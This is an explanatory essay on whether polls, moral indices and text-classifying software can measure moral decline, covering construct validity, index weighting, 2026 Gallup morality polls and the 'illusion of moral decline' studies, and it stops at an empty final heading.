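# Can automated systems measure moral decline in a population?

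## What a measurement of moral decline would have to show

Pollsters, social scientists and, more recently, people who build text-analysis software try to measure whether a population's morals are changing. Moral decline is a change in a population's conduct or values that someone judges to be for the worse by a stated standard. Without that judgement, the same change is moral drift. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* reports that 80% of US adults said in May 2026 that moral values in the country were getting worse. That figure would show that Americans have become worse people only if respondents meant roughly the same thing by "moral values", knew how other people behave now, remembered accurately how people behaved in the past, and judged the difference by a standard that the reader of the poll accepts.

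### Four things that can decline

Some claims of moral decline are about conduct, such as how often people lie, steal, cheat or help a stranger. Others are about values, meaning what people approve of and condemn. A claim can also rest on moral language, such as how often newspapers or social media posts mention cruelty or loyalty. Or it can rest on what people believe about other people's morals, which Gallup's question records.

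These can change separately. A country can grow more accepting of divorce while its divorce rate stays flat. Newspapers can print more about cheating because reporters have started to expose it, even as cheating falls. In YouGov's *Most Americans say public behavior has gotten worse*, 74% of Americans rate public behavior as worse than ten years ago, and 14% rate their own manners as worse. Taken as reports of conduct, the two figures are hard to reconcile unless a small minority has become much ruder or many people judge their own manners too favorably.

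In *The illusion of moral decline*, the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) analyse survey questions about change ("is it getting better or worse?") separately from questions about how people behave at present. They also note that some of the questions about change don't specify which values respondents should consider. When Gallup asked Americans in 2022 to name the country's most important moral problem, the most common answer, lack of consideration for others, drew 18%. The rest named something else or nothing, so a single percentage for "moral values" combines opinions about quite different subjects.

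### Constructs, reliability and validity

Researchers cannot observe honesty or moral character directly, as they can height. Psychologists met this problem early with traits such as anxiety. The standard treatment is still *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to show itself in test performance. More broadly, a construct is what a measure is meant to capture. An indicator is something observable, such as an answer, a count or a rating, that a researcher takes as evidence of the construct.

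Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same score. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, for a given use. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On this account, Gallup's question can't be called valid or invalid without specifying what its answers are taken to measure. It may be a good measure of how pessimistic Americans are about each other but a poor measure of how they behave. Messick applies the same principles to groups and to social indicators such as the school dropout rate, so they also cover measurements of a whole society.

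A measure can be highly reliable and still invalid, and a little algebra shows why. The political scientist Boris Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, writes a survey answer as

y = η + u + ε

where y is the recorded answer, η the person's real attitude, ε a random error peculiar to that person, and u an error that everyone in the same group shares, because of a clumsy translation, say, or a local habit of choosing extreme answers. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale and the shared error is half a point. Averaging over 1,000 people shrinks the random part to about 0.06 points (2 divided by the square root of 1,000). The shared half-point does not shrink at all. A second survey of the same kind would give nearly the same average, which is what reliability means, and both would be wrong by half a point. A bigger sample only makes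 the wrong answer more precise.

Messick divides the ways a measurement can go wrong into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow. A questionnaire on sexual ethics alone, for instance, would miss the consideration for others that respondents mention most. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score also reliably picks up something else. For example, the share of Republicans who told Gallup that moral values were getting worse fell from 97% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, and it's hard to believe that an improvement in the nation's conduct explains the drop.

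Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency, a form of reliability in which the items of a test agree closely with one another, may lower validity. If a researcher replaced ten varied questions about honesty with ten rewordings of one question about shoplifting, the answers would agree closely, but the scale would measure attitudes to shoplifting instead of honesty in general.

When there is no true value to check a measure against, Cronbach and Meehl propose validating it by spelling out what the construct should and should not go together with, and then testing those expectations. They call the web of expected relations a nomological network. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That alone could mean that the test measures either anxiety or academic ambition. But the test also correlates 0.45 with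 friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

A test may measure its intended trait only in part. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not part of creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the test's reliable variance must reflect something else, so at most 84% can reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, then about 36% is a tentative lower bound. Published claims about moral decline rarely include such bounds.

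Cronbach and Meehl also say that a test can be publicly validated only if its users share roughly the same theory of the construct. If one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. People who disagree about whether morality includes chastity or obedience are in the same position.

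A concept that starts out vague can still become measurable. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the thermometer began as a stand-in for the sense of touch and then replaced it, because observers agreed more closely on its readings, the readings followed regular laws, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained them. No theory of comparable strength yet links lying, generosity and views on abortion, so a moral index is still closer to judging temperature by touch than to measuring it with a thermometer.

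### Causes of answers and ingredients of an index

An index of moral decline combines several indicators, which can relate to the construct being measured in two ways. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the indicators, whereas in a formative measure, the indicators make up the construct. The usual example of a formative measure, also given in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures* (Edwards and Bagozzi, 2000), is socioeconomic status, which is defined by a person's occupation, education and income and isn't thought to cause that income.

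The equations run in opposite directions. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, write the reflective case as

y₁ = α₁ + λ₁η + ε₁, y₂ = α₂ + λ₂η + ε₂, and so on,

with one hidden quantity η behind every indicator, a coefficient λ for how strongly each indicator responds to it, a constant α, and an error. The formative case is

C = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where C is the index, the x's are its ingredients and the w's are weights. There is no error term, because the index simply is the weighted sum. Bollen and Bauldry also describe an intermediate case in which indicators cause a hidden quantity without fully determining it, as divorce, job changes and moving home cause exposure to stress.

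If moral decline is reflective, something like a general weakening of conscience causes the separate trends. Lying, cheating and neglect of neighbours should then tend to rise together, which data can contradict. If it is formative, the trends need not be related, and the choice of weights may determine the result. In an invented country where honesty improves by 5 points and helpfulness falls by 5, an index that weights honesty at 0.6 and helpfulness at 0.4 rises by 1 point. With the weights swapped, the index falls by 1 point, even though people's behaviour is the same.

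Researchers disagree about whether the widely used index of emancipative values is reflective or formative. The index draws on twelve questions in the World Values Survey, a long-running programme of national surveys, about independence in children, divorce, abortion, homosexuality, gender equality and popular say in government. Sokolov found that answers to these questions correlate differently in different parts of the world, which undermines comparison between countries if the index is reflective. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who defend the index, reply that it is formative, so the answers need not correlate. They would judge it by how well it predicts other things, and they report that their value measures account for 60% to 80% of the variation in indicators of development, cultural heritage and institutional performance across some 100 countries.

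Sokolov answers that if the next survey dropped one component of the index, researchers would expect to estimate it from the others, which makes the components interchangeable signs of one underlying thing. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, likewise find too little theoretical argument for the formative reading, and complain that its proponents do not address the difficulty of validating such an index. Predictive success is a weak defence of the index, because a score can predict a country's institutions well by picking up wealth or schooling.

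Welzel and Inglehart accept that their index measures how far a population is from the ideal of a liberal and equal society, which Sokolov calls "essentially normative measurement". Any index of moral decline also needs an ideal to measure against, so a religious traditionalist could score the same twelve answers against a different ideal and report the opposite trend.

### Three families of instrument

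In values surveys, researchers periodically ask samples of the population the same questions and calculate averages or percentages for what people approve of. Some surveys also include questions about conduct, such as how often respondents have carried a stranger's bags. Anomie scales are short questionnaires about anomie, a condition in which a society's shared norms and social regulation have weakened. Respondents typically agree or disagree with statements about whether other people are trustworthy or whether rules still matter. Much of the data therefore consists of beliefs about other people, and researchers treat the average response as a sign of the state of society.

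Text classifiers are programs that assign labels, such as "harm" or "care", to posts, articles or books. Researchers count the labels by month or year and treat a change in the count as a change in moral concern. Most of these programs are based on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They are far cheaper per observation than interviews and can be applied to texts from periods when nobody ran a survey, but they measure only language. None of the three families of methods observes conduct directly, so a claim that people behave worse needs further argument.

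### From construct to action

Getting from an idea of morality to a decision takes several steps. Political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier devised a scheme for the first few: a broad background concept, a precise "systematized" version of it, an instrument, and the resulting measurements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) apply this scheme to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, and observe that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument. A claim of decline also needs a trend and a verdict, and an automated system may add a trigger, a rule that starts an action when an indicator crosses a threshold.

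| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where error enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the construct | A broad idea of morality | A definition precise enough to test | The definition leaves out part of the idea |
| Building the instrument | The definition | Questions, or a labelling program | The instrument responds to something else |
| Collecting data | People or texts | Answers or labels | The sample differs from the population, or labels are wrong |
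| Estimating a trend | Results from several dates | A change, with a margin of error | The instrument or the sample changed between dates |
| Judging the trend | The change and a standard | A verdict of decline, improvement or mere drift | People dispute the standard |
| Acting | The verdict and a trigger | A policy or an intervention | The action does no good, or does harm |

An error at one step passes to the next, usually unnoticed. Suppose a classifier mistakes sarcasm for sincere praise, and sarcasm becomes more common. The labels then show a rise in praise. A statistician who receives only the labels will estimate that rise correctly and report it with a narrow margin of error. If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of being sound and they failed independently, all six would be sound only 53% of the time.

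That sum is too simple, because steps that share data or software tend to fail together. It also assumes that the steps join up in the first place. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, a paper on AI testing, argues that good evidence for each of two links doesn't amount to good evidence for the two combined:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr(C) means that an inference C has enough support for its declared use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing the first inference and then the second from its result. The combined inference lacks support when the first study ends with one object, population or outcome and the second begins with another. Often both studies use the same word, which hides the difference. Suppose one study shows that a classifier labels posts for "care" much as human readers do, and another shows that people who score high for "care" on a questionnaire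 give more to charity. Even if both are right, it doesn't follow that a fall in "care" posts means less giving, because nobody has connected the posts to the questionnaire.

AI evaluation offers a fair idea of how often researchers check that their measurements are valid. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers use to compare language models. Some 78% of the articles defined what they were testing, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Contested definitions were common among tests of qualities such as "harmlessness", which are about the closest that field comes to measuring morals. The reviewers' own judgements also had limited reliability. On the 46 papers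 that two of them coded, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The last step in the table needs its own kind of evidence. According to Messick, reading a score as a description requires construct validity. Using the score also requires evidence that it is relevant to the purpose, evidence that the benefits of using it justify the costs, and an appraisal of the social consequences. If a survey correctly showed that acceptance of divorce had risen by 20 points, a ministry that wanted to respond with compulsory marriage counselling would still need evidence from outside the survey that the change harms someone, that counselling would reduce the harm, and that the counselling wouldn't do more damage than the divorces.

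Some measurement specialists object that including consequences overloads the idea of validity, and that consequences belong under policy. Messick replies that the label a researcher puts on a score already contains values, and "decline" is an especially clear example. But he grants that harm following from an accurate score is a problem of social policy, and that only harm caused by a defect in the measurement counts against validity. Whether consequences are classed under validity or policy, whoever sets the trigger has to supply the extra evidence. The public also seems to treat description and action as separate questions. In the Gallup poll in which 80% saw moral values getting worse, 45% wanted the government to promote moral values and 50% wanted it to stay out.

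## Deciding which changes count as decline

In June 2026 two readers of one Gallup survey accepted the same numbers and drew opposite conclusions, because they judged them by different standards.

Every year since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether they consider various behaviors morally acceptable or morally wrong. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) explains that respondents are asked to answer regardless of whether they think the behavior should be legal. According to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, acceptance of five of the 20 behaviors fell by six to nine percentage points between 2025 and 2026. The news site Zeale (2026) reports that acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, of having a baby outside marriage from 67% to 58%, and of gambling from 63% to 57%. The other two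 behaviors were sex between teenagers and the cloning of animals.

These falls are probably not just sampling noise, though gambling is a borderline case. Gallup interviewed 1,001 people, with a margin of error of ±4 points. If the 2025 poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 1.4 times as large, or 5.7 points for percentages near 50%. The six-point fall for gambling is barely larger than that, but it continues a longer downward trend from about 70% acceptance in 2022.

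Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026) linked the results to a Republican resurgence, growing religiosity among young men and a backlash against LGBTQ+ advances. James Conley, the Catholic bishop of Lincoln, Nebraska, shared the article on X but objected to its framing. He saw a "trend toward more sound moral reasoning, particularly among younger generations." Megan Brenan of Gallup was more cautious. She told Axios that the numbers might reflect a pendulum swinging back toward moderation or "a real beginning of something."

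Reversing the scoring is enough to turn one reading into the other:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept birth control | 90 | 83 | −7 |
| Accept having a baby outside marriage | 67 | 58 | −9 |
| Accept gambling | 63 | 57 | −6 |
| Average score if acceptance is good | 73.3 | 66.0 | −7.3 |
| Average score if acceptance is bad (100 minus the above) | 26.7 | 34.0 | +7.3 |

More generally, a verdict on a set of moral trends has the form

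V = s₁w₁Δ₁ + s₂w₂Δ₂ + …

where each Δ is the measured change in one item and w is its weight. The sign s is +1 if the standard treats an increase as an improvement, −1 if it treats an increase as a deterioration, and 0 if it is indifferent. The poll supplies only the Δs. Software could update them every hour, and somebody would still have to choose the signs and weights.

People who disagree about whether one change is decline may agree about another. Acceptance of the death penalty also hit a record low in the same poll, at 52%, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) focuses on that result. A Catholic who follows current church teaching would welcome lower acceptance of both contraception and executions, while many progressives would welcome only lower acceptance of executions. Gallup found Republicans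 43 points more likely than Democrats to accept the death penalty, and Democrats 55 points more likely than Republicans to accept abortion, so there is no single scale from strict to permissive on which a whole country can move.

### Candidate standards

A fixed moral code, such as a religious teaching or a doctrine of human rights, defines decline the same way for every year. This makes 1950 and 2026 comparable and allows for the possibility that an entire society is wrong. But the results will convince only people who accept the code. *The Global Morality Quotient* (Sears, 2025), a self-published ranking of 200 countries, counts abortion, gambling, pornography and prostitution against a country, along with violent crime, property crime and drug use. By contrast, *World Index of Moral Freedom*, by Kohl and Pina, opens with a passage from the economist Frédéric Bastiat that presents liberty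 as the solution to the problems of human relationships. By that standard, lifting a ban on gambling is presumably an improvement.

Others would hold a society to its own past standards. *Measuring the health of the American republic* (Wheat and Dayaratna, July 2026) announced an initiative by the advocacy group Advancing American Freedom to gauge how well the country's founding principles endure. Anyone using such a standard has to choose a date and decide whether to use what people professed then or what they did. Many of the American founders professed equality but owned slaves, so abolition, which brought the country closer to their principles, would count as decline if the standard were their practice.

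The starting date also matters for the Gallup results. Americans still accept most of the behaviors more than they did in 2001, 25 years ago, but they have become stricter about birth control since 2022, when 92% accepted it. If a change is bad because it departs from past values, both of these changes count as decline.

Present standards have the opposite defect. If approval of some practice rises from 30% to 70% over forty years, the change is decline by the values most people held at the start and progress by the values most people hold at the end. The verdicts would be the same if approval had fallen from 70% to 30%. Any reversal of majority opinion counts as decline by the old view and progress by the new one, so neither verdict is informative about whether the society's values have declined.

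Present standards work better for judging conduct, because people can fall short of what they themselves believe. The Moral Decay Index (2026), a website that calls itself a nonpartisan editorial project, examines whether Americans' public behavior still matches the values they say they hold. This comparison can show decline, but a gap between values and behavior can close either because behavior improves or because people lower their standards. If people stopped condemning tax evasion but kept evading tax, few would call that an improvement, even though their behavior would be more consistent with their values.

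A more demanding standard is what people would endorse on reflection, after learning the relevant facts and hearing the best objections. It allows that a majority may be mistaken without assuming a particular moral code, but nobody can observe it directly. The nearest practical substitute is perhaps deliberative polling, which the philosopher Anna Alexandrova describes in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* Organisers bring together a representative sample of the public, brief them with material from experts, and have them discuss a question in small groups under a trained moderator. They then compare participants' attitudes before and after. The results show what one group thought after one discussion, and different briefing papers might have produced a different answer.

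The remaining option is to record moral drift without judging it, which lets people with opposite moral codes use the same record. Gallup mostly does this. In its article, it reports that Americans grew more accepting of most of the behaviors over two decades and that the trend has lately "plateaued or pulled back", but it doesn't say whether either development was good.

Someone still has to decide what to record. Nine of Gallup's 20 items concern sex, marriage, contraception or pornography. None covers lying, stealing or neglecting other people, so the results would not show even a large change in attitudes to honesty.

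The answer options also affect which changes a survey can detect. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 43% of Australians said gambling was not a moral issue, and 25% called it morally acceptable. Hedoin's *"Demoralization" and Moral Progress* uses "demoralization" for the process by which people stop judging a practice morally. From Pew surveys of seven North American and European countries in 2014 and 2025, Hedoin concludes that the United States has undergone significant demoralization while France has moved the other way. Gallup's choice between "acceptable" and "wrong" would miss a person's move from "acceptable" to "not a moral issue", and would not distinguish someone who came to approve of gambling from someone who stopped seeing it as a moral question. A liberal might welcome demoralization as a gain in tolerance, while a traditionalist might consider it worse than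 open disagreement.

### How weights decide the direction of an index

Even when people agree on which changes are good and which are bad, the weights they give them can reverse the direction of an index, as in the earlier example of honesty and helpfulness. In an invented country, everyone agrees that honesty, help for strangers and family stability are good things. Over ten years, honesty improves by 4 points, help for strangers improves by 1 and family stability falls by 6.

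| Weight on honesty | Weight on helping | Weight on family stability | Change in the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −2.6 |

If someone picked the weights at random, with every combination that adds up to 1 equally likely, the index would fall about 51% of the time and rise about 49%. In this country, the data alone therefore give almost no indication of whether the index rises or falls. If all three trends had pointed the same way, any positive values would have given the same direction, and the choice of weights would have affected only the size of the change.

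Equal weights may look like a way to avoid the choice. Sears uses them, in the formula

MQ = 100 × (1 − average of seven normalized indicators)

where 0 is the best national value in the world for an indicator and 1 is the worst. Most of the indicators use min–max scaling, which places each country according to how far it lies between those two extremes. This sets an exchange rate between quite different things. Suppose national homicide rates run from 0 to 50 per 100,000 people, and gambling revenue from $0 to $1,000 per person. One extra killing per 100,000 people then raises the homicide indicator by 0.02, and so does an extra $20 of gambling revenue per person on the gambling indicator. If the country with the most gambling doubled its revenue to $2,000 per person, the equivalent of one killing would become $40 everywhere else. It's doubtful that anyone would defend either rate if asked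 directly.

Sears reports that varying the data by 10% moves the United States fewer than two places from its rank of 187th. This tests the effect of errors in the data, but it doesn't show how the ranking would change if someone removed gambling from the list or gave homicide five times its weight. Critics are most likely to dispute these choices. The pornography indicator also uses each country's share of world production, so a country can score badly on it just because it is large.

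The Moral Decay Index uses very different measures. Its eight "lenses" include political polarization, income inequality, trust in institutions and mental health, but not abortion, gambling or prostitution. It has also withdrawn its numerical scores, on the grounds that "a reproducible calculation record is not available". Without such a record, a reader can't tell whether a change in the score reflects a change in the country or in how the score was calculated.

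An index can publish the weights it gives to different kinds of change. The Distraction Index's *Methodology*, which concerns damage to American democracy rather than morals, lists seven factors with weights from 0.22 for election integrity down to 0.06 for enabling violence or intimidation. An event with the maximum rating on election integrity and zero on everything else gets 22 points out of 100 before further adjustments, while one with the maximum rating only on violence gets 6. Publishing the weights doesn't make them right, but it lets anyone who thinks violence deserves more see exactly where they disagree and recalculate.

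### Mixed claims

Alexandrova's paper examines whether research that depends on such choices can be objective, with the science of well-being as its main example. A claim such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is empirical, since evidence could count against it, but it also depends on a view about what it is for a life to go well. Alexandrova calls a hypothesis mixed if it asserts a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. "Falling church attendance causes moral decline" and "social media causes moral decline" would both be mixed claims.

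The value judgement in a mixed claim is part of what the claim means. Values also enter science in other ways, for example when they influence what researchers study, how they may treat their subjects, or how much evidence they demand before announcing that a drug is dangerous.

The traditional remedy comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished judging something against an ideal one endorses from estimating how far it has the features the ideal specifies. Alexandrova turns this distinction into a procedure for replacing mixed claims with conditional ones. A researcher would say that if falling acceptance of contraception is moral decline, then American morals declined in 2026, rather than asserting the decline outright. People who disagree about the morality of contraception could all accept the conditional claim.

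Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". Researchers could borrow the community's own definition, but members of a community disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself a value judgement. They could test every definition, but there are too many, and making a shortlist requires judging which are plausible. Or they could leave values to philosophers or elected officials and study only the facts. She argues that this fails too, because value judgements recur throughout the research, even in practical details of the protocol, and because researchers learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew how institutional care affected orphans.

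She would therefore keep mixed claims and guard against two dangers. Imposition means building in a view that the people under study have good reason to reject. Inattention means failing to notice that one has made a value judgement, and her example is a UK Treasury economist's remark that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Her three rules are to make the value judgements explicit, to check whether the finding holds under rival values, and, if it doesn't, to put the choice of values to a public deliberation that includes researchers, policymakers and the people the measure will affect.

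Between 2010 and 2012, the UK Office for National Statistics published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they were complete and well balanced. The final measure combined happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with items such as life expectancy and educational achievement.

A measure of moral decline could easily satisfy the rule about explicitness with a page listing its signs and weights. Some indicators would also pass the test of rival values. Almost any moral code treats a fall in murder as an improvement. Gallup found that 89% of Americans call extramarital affairs morally wrong, with similar views in all parties, so a measure of infidelity would start from fairly wide agreement. Birth control, babies outside marriage and gambling fail the test, as the reversed scores show.

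The comparison with well-being fails for deliberation, because opponents in a moral dispute often disagree about whether the same item is good or bad. The statistics office could settle disputes about well-being by adding items, since someone who cares most about happiness will seldom object to counting life expectancy as well. But if a moral index counts acceptance of birth control once as a good and once as an evil, with equal weight, the two entries cancel and the item contributes nothing. A vote would settle which way to count it, but only by overruling the losers, which brings back the danger of imposing one side's values on the other.

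Asking a population to set the standard for its own morals is also somewhat circular. A society that had grown more callous might well choose a standard that excused callousness. If a new panel revised the standard every ten years, the index could move because the new panel held different views. Keeping the 2026 standard forever would avoid this, but it would eventually become another past standard.

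Alexandrova claims only that values which survive an open and inclusive procedure deserve some trust, at least from those who had a hearing, and she admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work. That seems right for well-being. For contested moral questions, the procedure could at most produce a statement of the form "by the standard that this panel adopted, morals declined", which is close to Nagel's conditional with a better-justified "if". That would still be better than an index whose makers do not disclose their standard. Whether a government should publish such an index is a further question of legitimacy.

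### Moral progress and its sceptics

Anyone who thinks a society can decline morally has to allow that it can also improve. Both verdicts on the United States appeared in 2026. In June, *Heritage Foundation's Culture Index Is a 'Five-Alarm Fire'* (O'Neil, 2026) reported on a conservative think tank's dire picture of the country. In November, *Everyone thinks America is in moral decline. Everyone is wrong* (Beauchamp, 2026) argued that data on attitudes and behavior look more like moral progress. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts that could make either verdict correct.

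The abolition of slavery is the standard example of moral progress. A sceptic will answer that people who hold modern values naturally approve of the changes that produced them. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous way of life, rather than the reverse. If moral views generally arise this way, a change of view shows that a way of life has changed, and there is no neutral position from which to call the new view better.

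Defenders of progress have tried to answer without assuming that modern values are correct. Alexandrova describes a tradition, that of the pragmatist John Dewey, in which objective values are those that survive public criticism and pass the test of "experiments in living". Elizabeth Anderson's case studies of Britain's abolition of slavery belong to this tradition. An investigator taking this approach would look at how opinion changed and ask, for instance, whether people who previously had no voice were heard and whether the predictions of slavery's defenders came true. Constructivists such as John Rawls appeal instead to what people would agree on in more or less ideal deliberation, which, again, nobody can observe.

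The sceptic can reply that deciding what counts as a successful experiment already takes values. Anderson answers part of this objection by comparing value judgements to scientific theories. Facts never logically entail a value judgement, but evidence never logically entails a theory either, and we still treat evidence as relevant to theories. In one of her examples, scholars who knew the longer-term consequences of divorce came to see it as a possible opportunity for personal growth as well as a loss. This is a good reason to revise a view of divorce that depends on its effects, but it won't persuade someone who believes that marriage is indissoluble whatever the effects. Much of the disagreement behind the Gallup numbers may be of that kind.

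Even if there is a correct answer about whether a change such as the acceptance of contraception counts as moral decline, no method yet exists for establishing it to the satisfaction of people who disagree. This is a problem for anyone building an index of moral decline. It hardly matters in practice for slavery, because agreement that slavery is wrong is now so wide.

The pragmatists' approach suggests testing Bishop Conley's reading against evidence of how people reach their opinions, because he attributes the change to sounder moral reasoning. Gallup asks only what the opinions are. Some of the details fit his reading poorly. Between 2025 and 2026, acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans. Those swings could be partly noise, since each party group in the sample probably contains only a few hundred people, and some Americans may have moved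 from one group to another. A proper test would require researchers to question the same people in both years and ask those who changed their minds why they did.

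## Perceived decline compared with reports and records of conduct

Nearly every moral code counts kindness and honesty as good, so a lasting fall in either would be moral decline by almost anyone's standard. Most people believe such a fall is under way. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested that belief against decades of survey data and concluded it is an illusion. They show convincingly that people perceive decline everywhere, but their evidence that no decline has happened is weaker.

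### Seventy years of perceived decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert searched the archives of the large polling organisations for questions about whether other people's morals had changed. They found 177, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, a majority said that morals had got worse. The share of respondents who said so changed little over those 70 years.

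For other countries, the paper uses 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 nations. Majorities reported decline on 86% of them. These questions were asked only between 1996 and 2007. The paper says that people in at least 60 nations have believed in moral decline for at least 70 years, but this combines a long American record with a short international one.

Some 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same about the treatment of gay people, so respondents weren't simply complaining about everything. They also reported more decline over longer periods than shorter ones, which fits a belief that decline is continuous.

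Because many of the archive questions were vague, the two psychologists ran their own studies, in which Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different dates on a scale from 1 to 7. In one study, 698 participants gave average ratings of 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for people in 2010 and 4.39 for people in 2020. In another, participants aged 18 to 69 gave average ratings of 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for the present. Older participants saw more total decline only because they were looking back over more years, and the decline per year was the same for young and old. Both liberals and conservatives saw a decline, though conservatives saw a larger one.

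The participants also blamed the decline they perceived both on individuals becoming worse over time and on worse young people replacing better old ones.

### Ratings of the present

If morals had fallen steadily for decades, people should have described those around them less favorably over time. To check this, Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether the respondent had been treated with respect the day before or had recently let a stranger go ahead in line. Pollsters had asked each question at least twice, at least ten years apart, and about 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the answers. In 33 further samples from other countries, with 7.4 million respondents, it explained less than 0.2%.

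These percentages sound like proof that nothing changed, but they are less conclusive than they look. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, the most detailed critique of the paper, points to a question about whether most people can be trusted. The share of Americans who said yes fell from about 45% to about 30% in roughly fifty years, yet the year explains only 0.8% of the variance. The blog's author suspected that the statistic makes a large change look small but wasn't sure. A short calculation confirms the suspicion. If pollsters ask a yes/no question at regular intervals and the share answering yes moves in a straight line by a total of D, then

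R² = D² / (12 × p × (1 − p))

where R² is the share of variance that the year explains and p is the average share answering yes. The 12 comes from the variance of evenly spaced values, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes/no answer. With D = 0.15 and p = 0.375, R² is 0.008, which is exactly the reported 0.8%. Most of the variance in a yes/no question comes from people disagreeing with each other in the same year, so even a large social change explains little of it. By the same formula, 0.3% corresponds to a shift of about nine percentage points on a question that splits people evenly.

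The paper's second statistical test has a similar weakness. It treats a change as negligible if it is within a tenth of a standard deviation. Trust fell by about three tenths of a standard deviation in total, but the test classed the fall as negligible, so it can't have been applied to the total change. If it was applied to the change per year, the answers to an evenly split question would have had to shift by five percentage points every year to count as a meaningful change.

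A better argument for stability is that the indicators did not move in a common direction. Mastroianni writes in a blog post about the paper that some rose a little, others fell a little, and the average did not change. A general decline in kindness and honesty should have lowered most of them. The data are good evidence against a steep and general decline since about 2000, but they are poor evidence about any single item, such as trust.

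### Biased exposure and biased memory

Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the belief in moral decline by combining two well-documented biases. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news media report plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, or lose more of their emotional force, so the past looks better than it did at the time.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose people judge a period by the number of good acts they can think of minus the number of bad ones. Every year, someone hears about 50 good acts and 50 bad acts by strangers, for a balance of 0. Ten years later, they remember 80% of the good acts and half of the bad ones, or 40 against 25, for a balance of +15. The past now seems better than the present, although nothing has changed. Among friends, they see 90 good acts and 10 bad ones each year, for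 a balance of +80. Ten years later, they remember 72 good acts and 5 bad ones, for a balance of +67, so their friends appear to have improved. People have no memories of the years before they were born, so this effect does not apply to those years.

The theory therefore predicts that the impression of decline should weaken or reverse when people judge those they know, and disappear when they judge the time before their birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested the first prediction with 283 participants, who said that people in general had become worse between 2005 and 2020, by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, but that people they knew personally had become better, by 0.23 points. In the second test, 387 participants gave people average ratings of 4.27 in the present, 4.96 in the year the participant turned 20 and 5.13 in the year the participant was born. The average ratings for 20 and 40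 years before birth were 5.14 and 5.05, with no significant differences between these earlier dates. People seem to think that moral decline began around the time they were born.

The test with acquaintances is the weaker of the two. Many participants were excluded for failing attention or consistency checks, and when the researchers included them, the perceived decline among people in general was no longer significant. The result could also arise because people tend to lose touch with friends who become unpleasant, so the acquaintances who remain after 15 years may really have improved.

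*Are people less moral than they used to be?* (Handley-Miner and M., 2024) repeated the test with birth years on 533 participants for Clearer Thinking, which replicates recent psychology papers. Participants again perceived moral decline after their birth but not before it. They gave equal ratings to people living 20 and 40 years before their birth, a comparison that the original data had left unsettled. *Replication of "The Illusion of Moral Decline" by Mastroianni & Gilbert* (Anderson, 2025), a student project with 86 participants, also found that people rate the present well below the past. Neither replication examined whether conduct has declined, so they support the finding that people believe in moral decline but not that the belief is false.

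Mastroianni and Gilbert call the two biases a viable candidate for explaining the belief in moral decline, but they don't claim to have shown that the biases cause it. Their explanation at least fits better than the idea that only old people or conservatives complain.

### Does the evidence show that the belief is false?

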